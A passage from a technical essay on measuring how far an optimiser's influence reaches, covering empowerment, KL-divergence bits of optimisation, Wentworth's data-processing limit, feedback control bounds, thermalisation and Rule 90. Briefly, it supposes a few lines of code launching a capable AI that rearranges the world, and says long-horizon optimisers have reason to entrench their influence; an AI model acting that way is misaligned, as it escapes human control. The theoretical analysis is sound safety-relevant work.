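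### Empowerment

An agent can have a great deal of control without using it. Empowerment measures this potential influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no wine to open at the moment. They define empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations. A channel is anything that carries a signal, and its capacity is the largest amount of information it can reliably carry. Here the agent sends the signal by acting and receives it by observing what happens next:

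$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the later observation $S$, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the entropy that remains once we know the action $A$. Their difference is the mutual information, which is how much we learn about the observation from knowing the action. We take the maximum over all probability distributions over the agent's actions, including ones the agent would never follow.

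If each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that observes its own location and can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. Over five moves, it has 3,125 possible sequences. In the open, these lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits. At the dead end of a long corridor, it can reach six squares, which gives 2.6 bits. With walls on all four sides, its empowerment is zero.

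Empowerment counts an agent's influence only if the agent can perceive it. Someone who posts an anonymous letter and never learns its effects gains no empowerment from it, even if the letter brings down a government. Measured empowerment also depends on which observations we include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. It also notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several agents that affect one another.

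*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows that an agent's potential influence can far exceed the influence it has when it behaves in a particular way. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, and all but one have the same effect. If it chooses each action equally often, the mutual information between action and result is only about 0.05 nats. Its empowerment is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because it could choose the unusual action half the time.

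Mutual information can also miss influence that an agent actually exercises. An agent that always takes an unusual action scores zero, just like an agent that never takes it, because an action that never varies carries no information. Yet the first agent's action may have made the world very different from how it would otherwise have been. To capture that difference, we have to compare the actual outcome with a reference distribution.

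Empowerment can also measure a change in other agents' options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment while a robot follows a given policy, allowing for the person to react to what they see along the way. Over ten steps with five possible actions at each, the person's empowerment can be at most 23 bits. Comparing the person's empowerment under different robot policies would show which policy leaves them with more influence, but not what they will do with it.

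In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) divide empowerment by the energy an agent uses. This resembles Benson-Tilsen's interest in things with large effects for their size, but it ranks a bomb differently, because a person who can only choose whether to detonate it has at most 1 bit of empowerment, however large the explosion. The score per joule also depends on whether we count the energy in the explosive or only the energy needed to press the button. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore regard such scores as comparable only when everyone counts energy the same way.

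### Four cases

We can test the four notions of reach on a butterfly, a bomb, a bank password and a thermostat. The butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil. The bomb destroys an occupied office block that had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of collapsing that day anyway. A person uses her bank password to send her savings to a cousin on another continent, and the money had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going there without her. She needs only a few keystrokes because the bank's systems carry out the transfer.

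The thermostat keeps a room within half a degree of 20°C for 100 days. Without it, the room would have had a 1 in 8 chance of being in that range on any given day. For simplicity, we treat the days as independent.

When an agent raises the probability of an outcome from $q$ to 1 and changes nothing else about the distribution, the KL divergence is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The table applies this formula to the outcome named in each case.

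| Case | Details of the weather changed after some months | Shift in probabilities | Extent of the shift | Other agents' options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | Nearly all | About 0 bits for a tornado | Close to the butterfly, briefly | No expected change |
| Bomb | Nearly all | 20 bits | One street, for years | Ended for those it kills, reduced for many others |
| Password | Nearly all | 10 bits | Two continents, for as long as the money lasts | Increased for one cousin |
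| Thermostat | Nearly all | 300 bits | One room, for 100 days | Slightly better for people in the room |

Counting changed variables does not distinguish the cases, because the bomb, the keystrokes and the heater all move air. The thermostat ranks first by a wide margin on probability shift, because it achieves a moderately unlikely result every day. Its score of 300 bits is too high, since real days are not independent, but a tenth of that would still beat the bomb. The password has the widest geographical reach. The bomb affects other people's options the most and may also have the longest-lasting effect.

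Empowerment gives a different ranking. If the thermostat's heater could hold the room at any of 16 temperatures that its sensor can tell apart, the thermostat would have 4 bits of empowerment, compared with the bomber's 1. The thermostat would have those 4 bits even though in practice it always aims for the same temperature.

"Stronger optimisers reach further" is therefore several claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another. Two of them matter most for deciding whether to limit an AI's optimisation.

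A fair test of whether harder optimisation changes more of the world has to count only changes that people could notice, such as furniture scattered by a flood, because almost any action eventually changes the fine details of the weather.

The second is that harder optimisation steers more, meaning that it makes particular outcomes more probable. This is close to true by definition for the outcome the agent wants. It is an open question whether it also holds for variables that the agent's goal does not mention, in distant places or at much later times.

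## How far steering carries

In *Optimization at a Distance*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that an optimising agent normally acts on things close to it to control something far away. He pictures the world as a causal network, in which two parts are far apart if many layers of other variables lie between them. If someone sends out invitations in March for a party in April, the layers might be the state of the world on each day in between. Distance can be in time as well as space, so a person who saves for her own retirement is also optimising at a distance.

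Wentworth uses distance to explain why a rock is not an agent. A person in a messy room might tidy it, but a rock would leave it much as it was. If we ignored distance, we could draw a boundary around the rock, call everything that crosses it an "action", and claim that the rock wants to do exactly what it does.

Distance also helps settle which of an agent's effects count as actions. A human body constantly collides with air molecules, and nobody would call each collision an action. Far away, these collisions matter only through a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth therefore defines an agent's actions as the part of its output that still affects things far away.

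One objection is that any distant goal can be rewritten as a nearby one. If $u(X)$ is the utility of the party $X$, then

$$u'(A) = E[u(X) \mid do(A)]$$

is an equally good utility function for the invitations $A$, where $do(A)$ means that the planner actually sends them. Wentworth accepts this but points out that the reverse translation can fail. Someone who cares only about the typeface on the invitations has a nearby goal that may correspond to no goal about the party.

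A commenter suggested that even an agent that cares only about its immediate surroundings would nearly always need to control distant things to get what it wants there. Wentworth replied that an agent with no use for distant things would stay in its own area and mostly not matter to him.

He compares optimisation at a distance to a phased array, a group of small antennas timed so that their waves add up to one strong beam. Many small actions can similarly combine into an influence that persists over a long distance.

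### Why bits of optimisation can only fall

Wentworth then proved a limit on this influence. Let $M_0$ be the agent's actions and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the layers between them and the target. Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the versions of the actual distribution $P$ and the reference distribution $Q$ for layer $i$. The proof assumes that each layer depends only on the one before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. It also assumes that the agent changes only the probabilities of its own actions, so the rule that leads from one layer to the next is the same with or without the agent.

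If we measure bits of optimisation by KL divergence, the claim is that

$$D_{KL}(P_{i+1}\,\|\,Q_{i+1}) \le D_{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)$$

The proof calculates the KL divergence of a pair of neighbouring layers in two ways. Both use the chain rule, by which the pair's divergence equals the divergence of one layer plus the average divergence that remains in the other once we know the first.

1. Start with the earlier layer. Once we know $M_i$, the same rule gives the probabilities for $M_{i+1}$ in both cases, so nothing remains. The divergence of the pair is $D_{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i)$.
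2. Start with the later layer. Knowing $M_{i+1}$ may leave the two distributions in disagreement about $M_i$. Call the average disagreement $R$. The divergence of the pair is $D_{KL}(P_{i+1}\,\|\,Q_{i+1}) + R$.
3. Both results describe the same pair, so $D_{KL}(P_{i+1}\,\|\,Q_{i+1}) = D_{KL}(P_i\,\|\,Q_i) - R$.
4. $R$ is an average of KL divergences, which are never negative. The later layer therefore cannot have more bits than the earlier one.

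Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

Suppose an agent sets a bit to 1, and at every later step the bit has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. Without the agent, the bit would have started out equally likely to be 0 or 1 and stayed that way, because flips in the two directions balance out. After $n$ steps, the agent's bit is 1 with probability $(1 + 0.8^n)/2$.

| Steps | Chance that the bit is 1 | Bits of optimisation left |
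|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |

We can check the first step against the proof. The agent's bit certainly began as 1. Under the reference distribution, the probability that it began as 1 is 90 per cent if it is 1 after one step, and 10 per cent if it is 0. The disagreement is 0.15 bits in the first case, which happens nine times in ten, and 3.32 bits in the second. The average, $R$, is 0.47 bits, which is exactly the amount lost in that step.

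An agent can overcome the noise by controlling more things nearby. Suppose it sets 1,001 separate bits to 1, and each goes through ten noisy steps. Each final bit is only slightly more likely to be 1 than 0, but the majority of them are 1 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The agent has used 1,001 bits of optimisation nearby to get almost one bit far away.

Repairing errors along the way is much more efficient. If the agent uses three copies, and a vote after every step resets all three to the majority value, about 0.24 bits survive ten steps instead of 0.008. But the environment must already contain something that holds the votes.

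Some influence doesn't fade at all. *The Telephone Theorem*, an earlier result that Wentworth builds on, illustrates this with the party game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. If the words change but every player keeps the message the same length, information about the length survives perfectly. In general, information passes from one step to the next without loss only if some feature of the later step exactly matches a feature of the earlier one.

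The marble in its 16-slot box illustrates this if a wall divides the slots into two groups of eight. Placing the marble in slot 3 takes 4 bits of optimisation. A level shake makes all eight slots on that side equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. Further shaking can't remove that bit because the marble can't cross the wall.

The theorem limits steering even though KL divergence also counts disturbance. Sorting the distant outcomes into "success" and "failure" is one more step in the chain, so it cannot add bits. An agent with 10 bits of optimisation over its actions can therefore make a distant outcome certain only if it already had a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. The agent could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to at most about 55 per cent.

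The limit is often so loose that it excludes almost nothing. A video-game player who can press or release each of 10,000 buttons every second for an hour has 36 million bits of control relative to random pressing. Any outcome the player can guarantee therefore has a probability of at least 1 in $2^{36,000,000}$ under random pressing. If the reference is a player who never touches the controls, a single press makes the divergence infinite, so the theorem sets no limit.

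A small number of bits can still have a large effect. Someone could send a distant server a few lines of code that start a very capable AI, which then rearranges the world. A few lines contain few bits, so random typing would produce them more often than we might expect. The theorem does limit how precisely the sender can choose the AI's aim, because specifying a particular aim takes more bits.

### What the proof assumes

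A reader pointed out that the inequality was already in a standard textbook, as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If all states are equally likely under the reference distribution, and stay so at later steps, a loss of KL divergence is the same as a rise in entropy.

The KL version also covers cases where entropy falls. Tilting the marble's box reduces the entropy of a randomly placed marble from 4 bits to 2. But a marble that someone put in slot 3 ends up in one of the same four slots, with the same probabilities, so tilting erases the 4 bits of optimisation that went into placing it.

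The reader's main complaint was that the proof needs an assumption Wentworth hadn't stated. His diagram included arrows from later layers back to earlier ones. Suppose the true order of causes is $M_0 \to M_2 \to M_1$. If these are three stages of the noisy bit, then $M_2$ has 0.53 bits of information about $M_0$ and $M_1$ has 0.32. Anyone who reads the layers in numerical order will think the signal grows stronger with distance. The reader suggested requiring every variable in a layer to come causally after those in the previous layer.

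Wentworth replied that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter if each layer separates everything before it from everything after it. This condition repairs the proof, provided the agent changes only the first layer. In the reader's example, $M_1$ does not separate $M_0$ from $M_2$, so Wentworth's condition excludes that example too.

The same reader doubted whether the theorem has a clear physical meaning. Moving a bell curve sideways produces a large KL divergence without making the outcome any more predictable, which does not look much like optimisation. It is also unclear whether the world is one fixed causal network. Whether a bacterium divides, and so becomes two variables instead of one, might depend on what the agent does. An agent might also change how another agent works, and so change the rules that connect one layer to the next. We can sometimes handle this by including the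 rules in the layer, such as the program a neighbour's computer is running. That makes the layers larger and harder to specify, so the theorem is easier to apply to a defined system than to the whole world.

The assumption also fails in a more ordinary way, when an agent looks before it acts. Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, which is on only when the switches are in different positions. Someone has left the upstairs switch up or down at random. An agent who sets the downstairs switch at random leaves the lamp on half the time. An agent who can see the upstairs switch can always leave the lamp off by copying that switch's position.

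The downstairs switch on its own shows no optimisation, because it is still up half the time, but the lamp has gained 1 bit. That bit seems to have no source because the layer of "actions" leaves out the upstairs switch, which affects both the agent and the lamp. If we include both switches, four combinations are equally likely by default and the agent allows only two, so the nearby layer also has 1 bit.

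This correction works in general. Let $A$ be the agent's action and $O$ what it observes, and suppose that the agent doesn't affect $O$ and that the reference action ignores it. Then for any later outcome $Y$,

$$D_{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,Q_Y) \le D_{KL}(P_A\,\|\,Q_A) + I(A;O)$$

where $I(A;O)$ is the mutual information between action and observation. An agent can therefore get distant bits from its control over its own actions or from fitting those actions to what it sees.

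### What a password unlocks

Contrary to what this might suggest, one bit of observation can add more than one bit of optimisation, because the world can contain locks. Wentworth had asked whether it could, measuring optimisation by channel capacity, which here is the most that someone who sees only the outcome could learn about a goal assigned to the agent at random.

Suppose an agent can send a million-bit message to a distant machine, along with a guess at a random 50-bit password. The machine carries out the message if the guess is right and otherwise does nothing. An agent that knows the password can control all one million bits of the outcome, while one that has to guess succeeds about once in a million billion attempts, so on average it controls less than a billionth of a bit. Learning the 50-bit password therefore increases an agent's control by about a million bits.

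Even a one-bit password can have a large effect. Without it, the agent gets half its messages through and controls about 500,000 bits, compared with a million if it has the password. The gain grows without limit as the message gets longer.

Wentworth came to expect that one extra bit of observation can at most roughly double an agent's optimisation, apart from a small additional gain. He reasoned that an agent without the bit can still guess it and be right half the time. The additional gain is needed for cases like the staircase lamp, where one bit of observation takes the agent from zero bits of optimisation to one, since doubling zero gives zero.

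The data-processing inequality holds exactly even when a message has to pass a lock. If an agent knows the 50-bit password and sends a chosen million-bit message, random typing would produce the same result with probability $2^{-50} \times 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so the distant outcome shows 1,000,050 bits of optimisation. Of these, 1,000,000 come from the agent's control over the message and 50 from matching its guess to the password. An agent without the password has the same million bits of control over what it sends, but loses nearly all of them at the lock.

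Someone also has to build the lock. In the earlier bank transfer example, a few keystrokes could move someone's savings because other people had built a system that responded to those keystrokes. Similarly, a person who steals the password to a player's online game account gains control over everything in it, which the player first had to accumulate.

We can count some of these requirements in a simple model where the whole world is a string of bits and its laws are a list of reversible operations, so no information disappears. Each operation swaps two bits if a third is 1. A small lock that swaps two bits only if two others match takes three such operations and two spare bits, one set to 0 and the other to 1.

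Because the laws are reversible, the lock cannot overwrite its target. It can only swap the target's old contents with the message, so the disorder moves to where the message used to be. The spare bits end up in a state that the agent cannot rely on, so the agent needs new prepared bits before it can use the lock again.

The agent also has to know how the lock works. In a world of a billion bits, it takes 30 bits to specify the position of one bit, and each of the three operations involves three positions. Describing the lock therefore takes 270 bits, even though it moves only one bit of the message. If the laws include a single operation that does the work of all three, the lock needs no spare bits and its description takes only four positions, or 120 bits. Listing the operations that move a million-bit message would then take 120 million bits, 120 times the length of the message.

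Steering takes much less information when the laws are regular. If the message and its target each occupy a continuous stretch of the string, the agent can replace the long list with a rule such as "repeat this for the next million bits", which takes about 140 bits in total. The real world has similar regularities. Chemists who know which catalyst turns nitrogen into ammonia can use that one fact to make enormous amounts of fertiliser.

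Gaps in the agent's knowledge of the laws gradually destroy its control. Suppose it doesn't know a fraction $u$ of the operations in a world of $N$ bits. Each unknown operation has some chance of scrambling one of the bits the agent relies on, so the number it can still rely on after $t$ operations is roughly

$$n(t) = n(0)\,e^{-ut/N}$$

In a world of a billion bits where the agent doesn't know one operation in ten, about 37 per cent of the bits are still reliable after ten billion operations. Although this world is deterministic, the agent's influence fades much as it does along a noisy chain.

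### What feedback adds

Control engineers studied the value of observation long before Wentworth's question. An open-loop controller acts without checking the state of the system, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller measures the state and responds to it, like a thermostat. In a letter of 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

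Here $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the amount by which a closed-loop controller reduces the system's entropy in one action, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest reduction any open-loop controller could achieve with the same set of actions. $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the system's initial state $X$ and the controller's choice $C$. Feedback can therefore increase the maximum entropy reduction by at most the information the controller has gathered about the initial state.

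*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a short proof. Suppose we see the controller choose action $c$. Because its choice depends on the state it measured, the distribution of possible states narrows from $p(x)$ to $p(x \mid c)$. The controller is then equivalent to an open-loop controller that always takes action $c$ and starts from the narrower distribution, so it can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ of the remaining entropy. Averaged over all actions, the final entropy is therefore at least $H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Subtracting this from the initial entropy $H(X)$ shows that the controller removes at most $H(X) - H(X \mid C) + \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, which is the theorem, because $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is the mutual information.

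The open-loop maximum has to be taken over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, because the controller could face any of them after a measurement.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a system is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look at the bit, it cannot reduce the entropy. If it looks, it can flip every 1 to a 0, which removes the full bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. These are the same numbers as for one step of the noisy chain, because a faulty sensor is a noisy step between the world and the controller.

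Controlling a chaotic system requires a continuous supply of information. If a small uncertainty about the state grows by a factor of $2^\lambda$ at each step, a controller must gather at least $\lambda$ bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd tested feedback on the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. In one simulation, small corrections from step 50 to step 150 kept the sequence close to a chosen value, but it became chaotic again as soon as the corrections stopped.

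The theorem covers only a single action, but later researchers have extended it. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg generalised the analysis from entropy to a broader class of costs. The 2021 paper also applies an information-based account of control to turbulence, using jets at a wall to reduce drag from the fluid flowing past it.

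*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, uses the theorem in the opposite direction. If something reduces entropy by more than any open-loop controller could, it must have information about its environment. The post compares earplugs, which block sound without detecting it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which measure the incoming sound and produce a wave that cancels it.

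The post illustrates the theorem with a guessing game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible, and may see some of the computer's bits before guessing. A good strategy is to copy the visible bits and guess 1 for the rest.

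| Bits seen | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed | Most the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The open-loop maximum here is 1 bit. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who guessed 11111 without looking would achieve this maximum, because the output would always be 00000.

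The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy, far more than the first four averaged. The game works like a password lock, where knowing most of the password is of little use without the rest. The theorem allows such uneven gains because it limits only the total, not the gain from each bit.

The theorem's lower bound can also be far below what an agent knows. Someone who saw only that a player had removed 2.17 bits could infer that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, when the player actually had 4.

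With a large lock, the open-loop term hides even more. If an agent always types the same password and happens to face the machine it unlocks, the agent can put a million random bits into a chosen state without observing anything. The open-loop maximum is therefore at least a million bits, so an agent that does the same by learning a 50-bit password stays well within the theorem's limit. Touchette and Lloyd show from the second law that any entropy an open-loop controller removes from a system must reappear in the controller or its environment, so the machine's surroundings have to absorb the entropy removed from the bits.

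An agent can also reduce entropy without reaching its goal. Suppose a woman has to go out and wants to be dressed for the weather, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. If she nearly always takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it when it doesn't, she must have some information about the weather. But the theorem cannot show this, because she could have made the outcome just as predictable by staying at home. Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't help, because the best open-loop result would then come from the most favourable starting state, and no information could improve on it.

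To steer something distant, an agent needs strong control over things nearby, information about the world, or existing leverage. Searching harder can help it choose better actions, but cannot make up for lacking all three. For example, if the world already contains a lock that opens with a short password, an agent with modest outputs that knows the password may steer more than a much stronger optimiser that does not.

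## Thermalisation as a measure of spreading influence

Influence can spread a long way without steering anything. Suppose someone pours a litre of water at 90°C into one end of an insulated bath holding 150 litres at 30°C. For a minute or two, a thermometer would show which end the hot water went into. Some hours later the whole bath is at 30.4°C, and no thermometer can show where the hot water went in.

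Physicists call this thermalisation. A local disturbance spreads through a system until local measurements no longer reveal it, except through its effect on conserved quantities. These are totals that the system's own motion can't change, which in the bath are the energy and the amount of water. From them you could still tell that someone had added a litre of hot water, but not at which end.

Thermalisation might therefore seem a natural way to measure how far an agent's influence has spread, but writing on AI alignment does not appear to have an agreed definition of such a measure. Daniel C's post on optimisation and entropy mentions thermalisation only as the process that destroys any pattern in waste heat. The measure tested below is an interpretation based on the physics, not an established proposal.

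### Chaos and conserved quantities

Chaos is a common cause of thermalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the technical name for the butterfly effect, "sensitive dependence". In the standard form, a small difference $\delta$ between two otherwise identical systems grows as

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

until it is as large as the system allows. The time $1/\lambda$, in which the difference grows about 2.7 times, is the Lyapunov time.

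Billiard balls show why small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a player shoots a ball along a line of others with a tiny error $\Delta\theta$ in the angle. The ball travels a distance $L$ and hits the next one off-centre by about $L\,\Delta\theta$. This sends the second ball away with an angular error of roughly $(L/2R)\,\Delta\theta$, where $R$ is the radius of a ball, and every further collision multiplies the error by the same factor of $L/2R$. If the balls have a radius of 3 cm and are 60 cm apart, the factor is about 10, so an error of a billionth of a radian becomes a large angle after nine collisions.

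On a table without friction, collisions pass energy from ball to ball but leave the total unchanged. Someone who knows the total energy to within 1 per cent will still know it that precisely after a thousand collisions, even though they can no longer predict where any ball is.

The laws of motion are reversible, so the exact positions and velocities of all the balls still determine how the player aimed. But that information now lies in relationships among many balls, and recovering it would take more precise measurements than anyone can make. Similarly, someone who learns only that two hidden coins match still can't tell whether either one shows heads or tails.

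The time this takes varies enormously. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of useful weather forecasts at about ten days. It gives Lyapunov times of typically less than a second for chaos in the brain's neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle. Beyond a system's Lyapunov time, a detailed model can predict worse than historical averages.

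### How fast influence can spread

In many materials, influence has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, which limits its speed. In 1972 Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved such a limit for quantum systems in which particles sit on a grid and interact only with others nearby. A common form of the Lieb–Robinson bound is

$$\|[A(t),B]\| \le c\,\|A\|\,\|B\|\,e^{-(d-vt)/\xi}$$

Here $B$ is an operation at one place now, and $A(t)$ is an operation at a distance $d$ after a time $t$. The square brackets stand for $A(t)B - BA(t)$, the difference between applying the two operations in one order and in the other. This difference is zero if neither operation can affect the other. The double bars give the largest size that the quantity inside them can have. The speed $v$, the length $\xi$ and the constant $c$ depend on the material.

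Suppose $v$ is 2 grid spacings per second and $\xi$ is 1 spacing. After 5 seconds, influence may have travelled 10 spacings. At a distance of 30 spacings, the exponential factor is $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths, so any influence there is negligible.

The limit applies to careful plans as well as accidental knocks. An agent can get round it only by using another route, such as sending a radio signal instead of shaking the floor. No route is faster than light, but almost everything within that limit is influenced at least slightly. Arbital points out that the moving atoms in a twitching thumb send out gravitational ripples, which eventually exert minute forces on atoms on the other side of the galaxy.

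The Lieb–Robinson bound gives the most that influence could have spread. To measure how much it has spread, physicists use out-of-time-order correlators. For two small kicks, $V$ at one place and $W$ at another, the usual quantity is

$$C(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\langle [W(t),V]^\dagger\,[W(t),V] \right\rangle = 1 - \mathrm{Re}\left\langle W(t)^\dagger\, V^\dagger\, W(t)\, V \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the state of the system, the dagger turns a kick into its reverse, and "Re" takes the real part of a complex number. The formula compares two procedures:

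1. Apply $V$. Let the system run for a time $t$, apply $W$, and run the system backwards for the same time.
2. Let the system run for a time $t$, apply $W$, and run it backwards for the same time. Then apply $V$.

If the influence of $V$ has not yet reached where $W$ acts, both procedures end in the same state and $C$ is 0. As the influence arrives, the final states diverge, and in a chaotic system $C$ typically rises to about 1. The name comes from the order of the kicks in the formula, which alternates between the two times. Physicists call the spread of information through the system "scrambling".

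Neither formula refers to a goal or a preferred outcome. An out-of-time-order correlator can show that a disturbance in one place has affected another, but not that it has made any particular result more likely there.

### One flipped cell

Spreading and steering are also separate in a much simpler system, Rule 90. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update together, and each becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

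We can run two copies of the same row, with one cell flipped in one copy, and count the cells that differ at each step. Flipping one input of an exclusive-or always changes the output, and flipping both never does, so the same cells differ for every starting row.

| Steps | Cells that differ | Distance from the flipped cell, on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 3 |
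| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3, 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2, 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

The number of differences is $2^s$, where $s$ is the number of 1s in the binary form of the step number. There are 8 differences after step 7 (111 in binary) but only 2 after step 8 (1000). The outermost differences still move outward by one cell per step, the fastest the rule permits.

Now suppose the starting row is random, with each cell equally likely to be 0 or 1 independently of the others. The exclusive-or of two independent fair coins is another fair coin, and a fair coin stays fair when turned over. Each cell therefore has a probability of 1/2 of being 1 at every step, with or without the flip. Someone who could compare both copies would see the disturbance spread, but someone who saw only one row could not tell whether a cell had been flipped. The KL divergence between the two cases is zero throughout,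 so the flip has not steered anything.

An agent that can see the row can steer with the same flip. After eight steps, the cell 8 places to the right of the agent's cell will be the exclusive-or of two starting cells, the agent's own and the one 16 places to its right. If the agent wants the resulting cell to be 1, it flips its own cell only if the two starting cells match. The resulting cell is then certain to be 1, so the agent has achieved 1 bit of steering. It causes less disturbance on average than an agent that always flips, because it leaves its cell alone half the time.

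Cells are harder to control after seven steps than after eight. After seven steps, each cell depends on eight starting cells. An agent that has seen only seven of them can do no better than chance, because the unseen cell is as random as a fair coin flip, which makes the result equally random. Small gaps in an agent's knowledge also prevent it from steering chaotic systems.

Rule 90 is only a toy model of thermalisation. In a thermalising system the disturbance stays spread out, but in Rule 90 it shrinks back to two cells whenever the step number is a power of two. Rule 90 is also irreversible, because several rows can lead to the same next row, and it has no energy to preserve a trace of what happened. All the randomness comes from the starting row.

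### Testing the measure

To apply these ideas to agents, we need separate numbers for how widely the world differs and how much of the difference shows up locally. Let $S(t)$ be the share of places that differ at time $t$ between two otherwise identical runs of the world, one with the agent and one without. Let

$$L(t) = \sum_r D_{KL}(P_{r,t}\,\|\,Q_{r,t})$$

where $r$ runs over small regions, and $P_{r,t}$ and $Q_{r,t}$ are the probabilities for region $r$ with and without the agent. An influence has thermalised if $S$ is large while $L$ has fallen almost to zero, apart from what conserved quantities contribute. The single flip in a random Rule 90 row has $L = 0$ from the beginning. In the bath, $L$ starts high and falls as the water mixes.

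A forest fire shows that a high score does not imply optimisation. A week after a spark lands, thousands of trees differ from how they would have been without it, so $S$ is large. The heat soon disperses, but charred trunks keep $L$ high for years. Yet the fire does not search for anything or correct its course. *The ground of optimization* would test a candidate optimiser by putting an obstacle in its way. A wide river stops the fire, whereas a robot sent to burn the same forest would look for a bridge.

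An archivist who preserves 10,000 letters for a century is nearly the opposite case. Suppose each letter would have had a 1 in 4 chance of staying legible without her, and she makes it certain. If the letters' chances are independent, she adds 2 bits to $L$ for each letter, or 20,000 bits in total, all inside one room. Her $S$ is far below the fire's if we again count only differences that people would notice.

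The letters look the same as they did on the first day, so she has changed almost nothing if we compare against that day instead of against a world without her.

Thermalisation is therefore a poor measure of optimisation strength. A high $S$ with a low $L$ means that a disturbance has dispersed, whether or not an agent caused it. A high $L$ means that a local difference has lasted, which could result from either steering or a fire.

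### What makes an effect last

Since most local differences fade, an agent with a long-term goal needs to put its influence into something that survives. Copying is one of the most effective ways to do this. A gene can affect a family for thousands of years, even after every molecule of the original has dispersed, because each generation copies it. Copying can also enlarge an effect without scrambling it. If a culture of 1,000 cells doubles every hour, ten extra cells at the start become 10,240 extra cells after ten hours. The difference has grown exponentially, but it is still 1 per cent of the culture, and a careful count would reveal it.

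Copies still accumulate errors, so they last much longer with error correction, as when the three bits are reset to their majority value after every noisy step. Maintenance does a similar job for objects. Someone who makes a chair and wants to keep it can put it in her house, lock the door and glue any leg that comes loose. The chair outlasts an identical one left on a beach because someone or something keeps reversing small changes. Once the repairs stop, it starts to decay too.

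The total amount of a conserved resource lasts without repair, but its arrangement may not. If an agent gathers a tonne of gold in a vault, ordinary chemistry will not destroy the gold atoms, but only the walls keep them together. Similarly, the extra energy in the warm bath remains but no longer indicates what anyone used it for. An agent can use a conserved quantity to steer outcomes only by choosing how much of it to add, remove or hold behind a barrier.

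An agent can also avoid chaos. AI Impacts uses the example of pinball, in which nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns. To play better, a player has to react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. City planners try to avoid chaos by keeping traffic flowing smoothly. Where chaos is unavoidable, an agent has to keep making corrections. For example, people who tried to control the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the seeding every day.

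Strong optimisers with long-term goals therefore have a reason to resist thermalisation in the things they care about. This reason is much weaker for an agent whose goal ends within a few hours.

### Waste heat and order

Keeping one place orderly usually disperses energy somewhere else. A refrigerator resists thermalisation inside its cabinet while causing it outside, because it keeps milk cold by moving heat into the kitchen, where its motor also releases heat.

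Because physics is reversible, some version of this is unavoidable, as it was for the password lock. If an agent always gets a randomly placed marble into slot 3 of a 16-slot box, it removes 4 bits of uncertainty about the marble's position, but not about the world as a whole. Daniel C distinguishes three ways to account for these bits.

The agent can release them into the environment as waste heat, as the refrigerator does.

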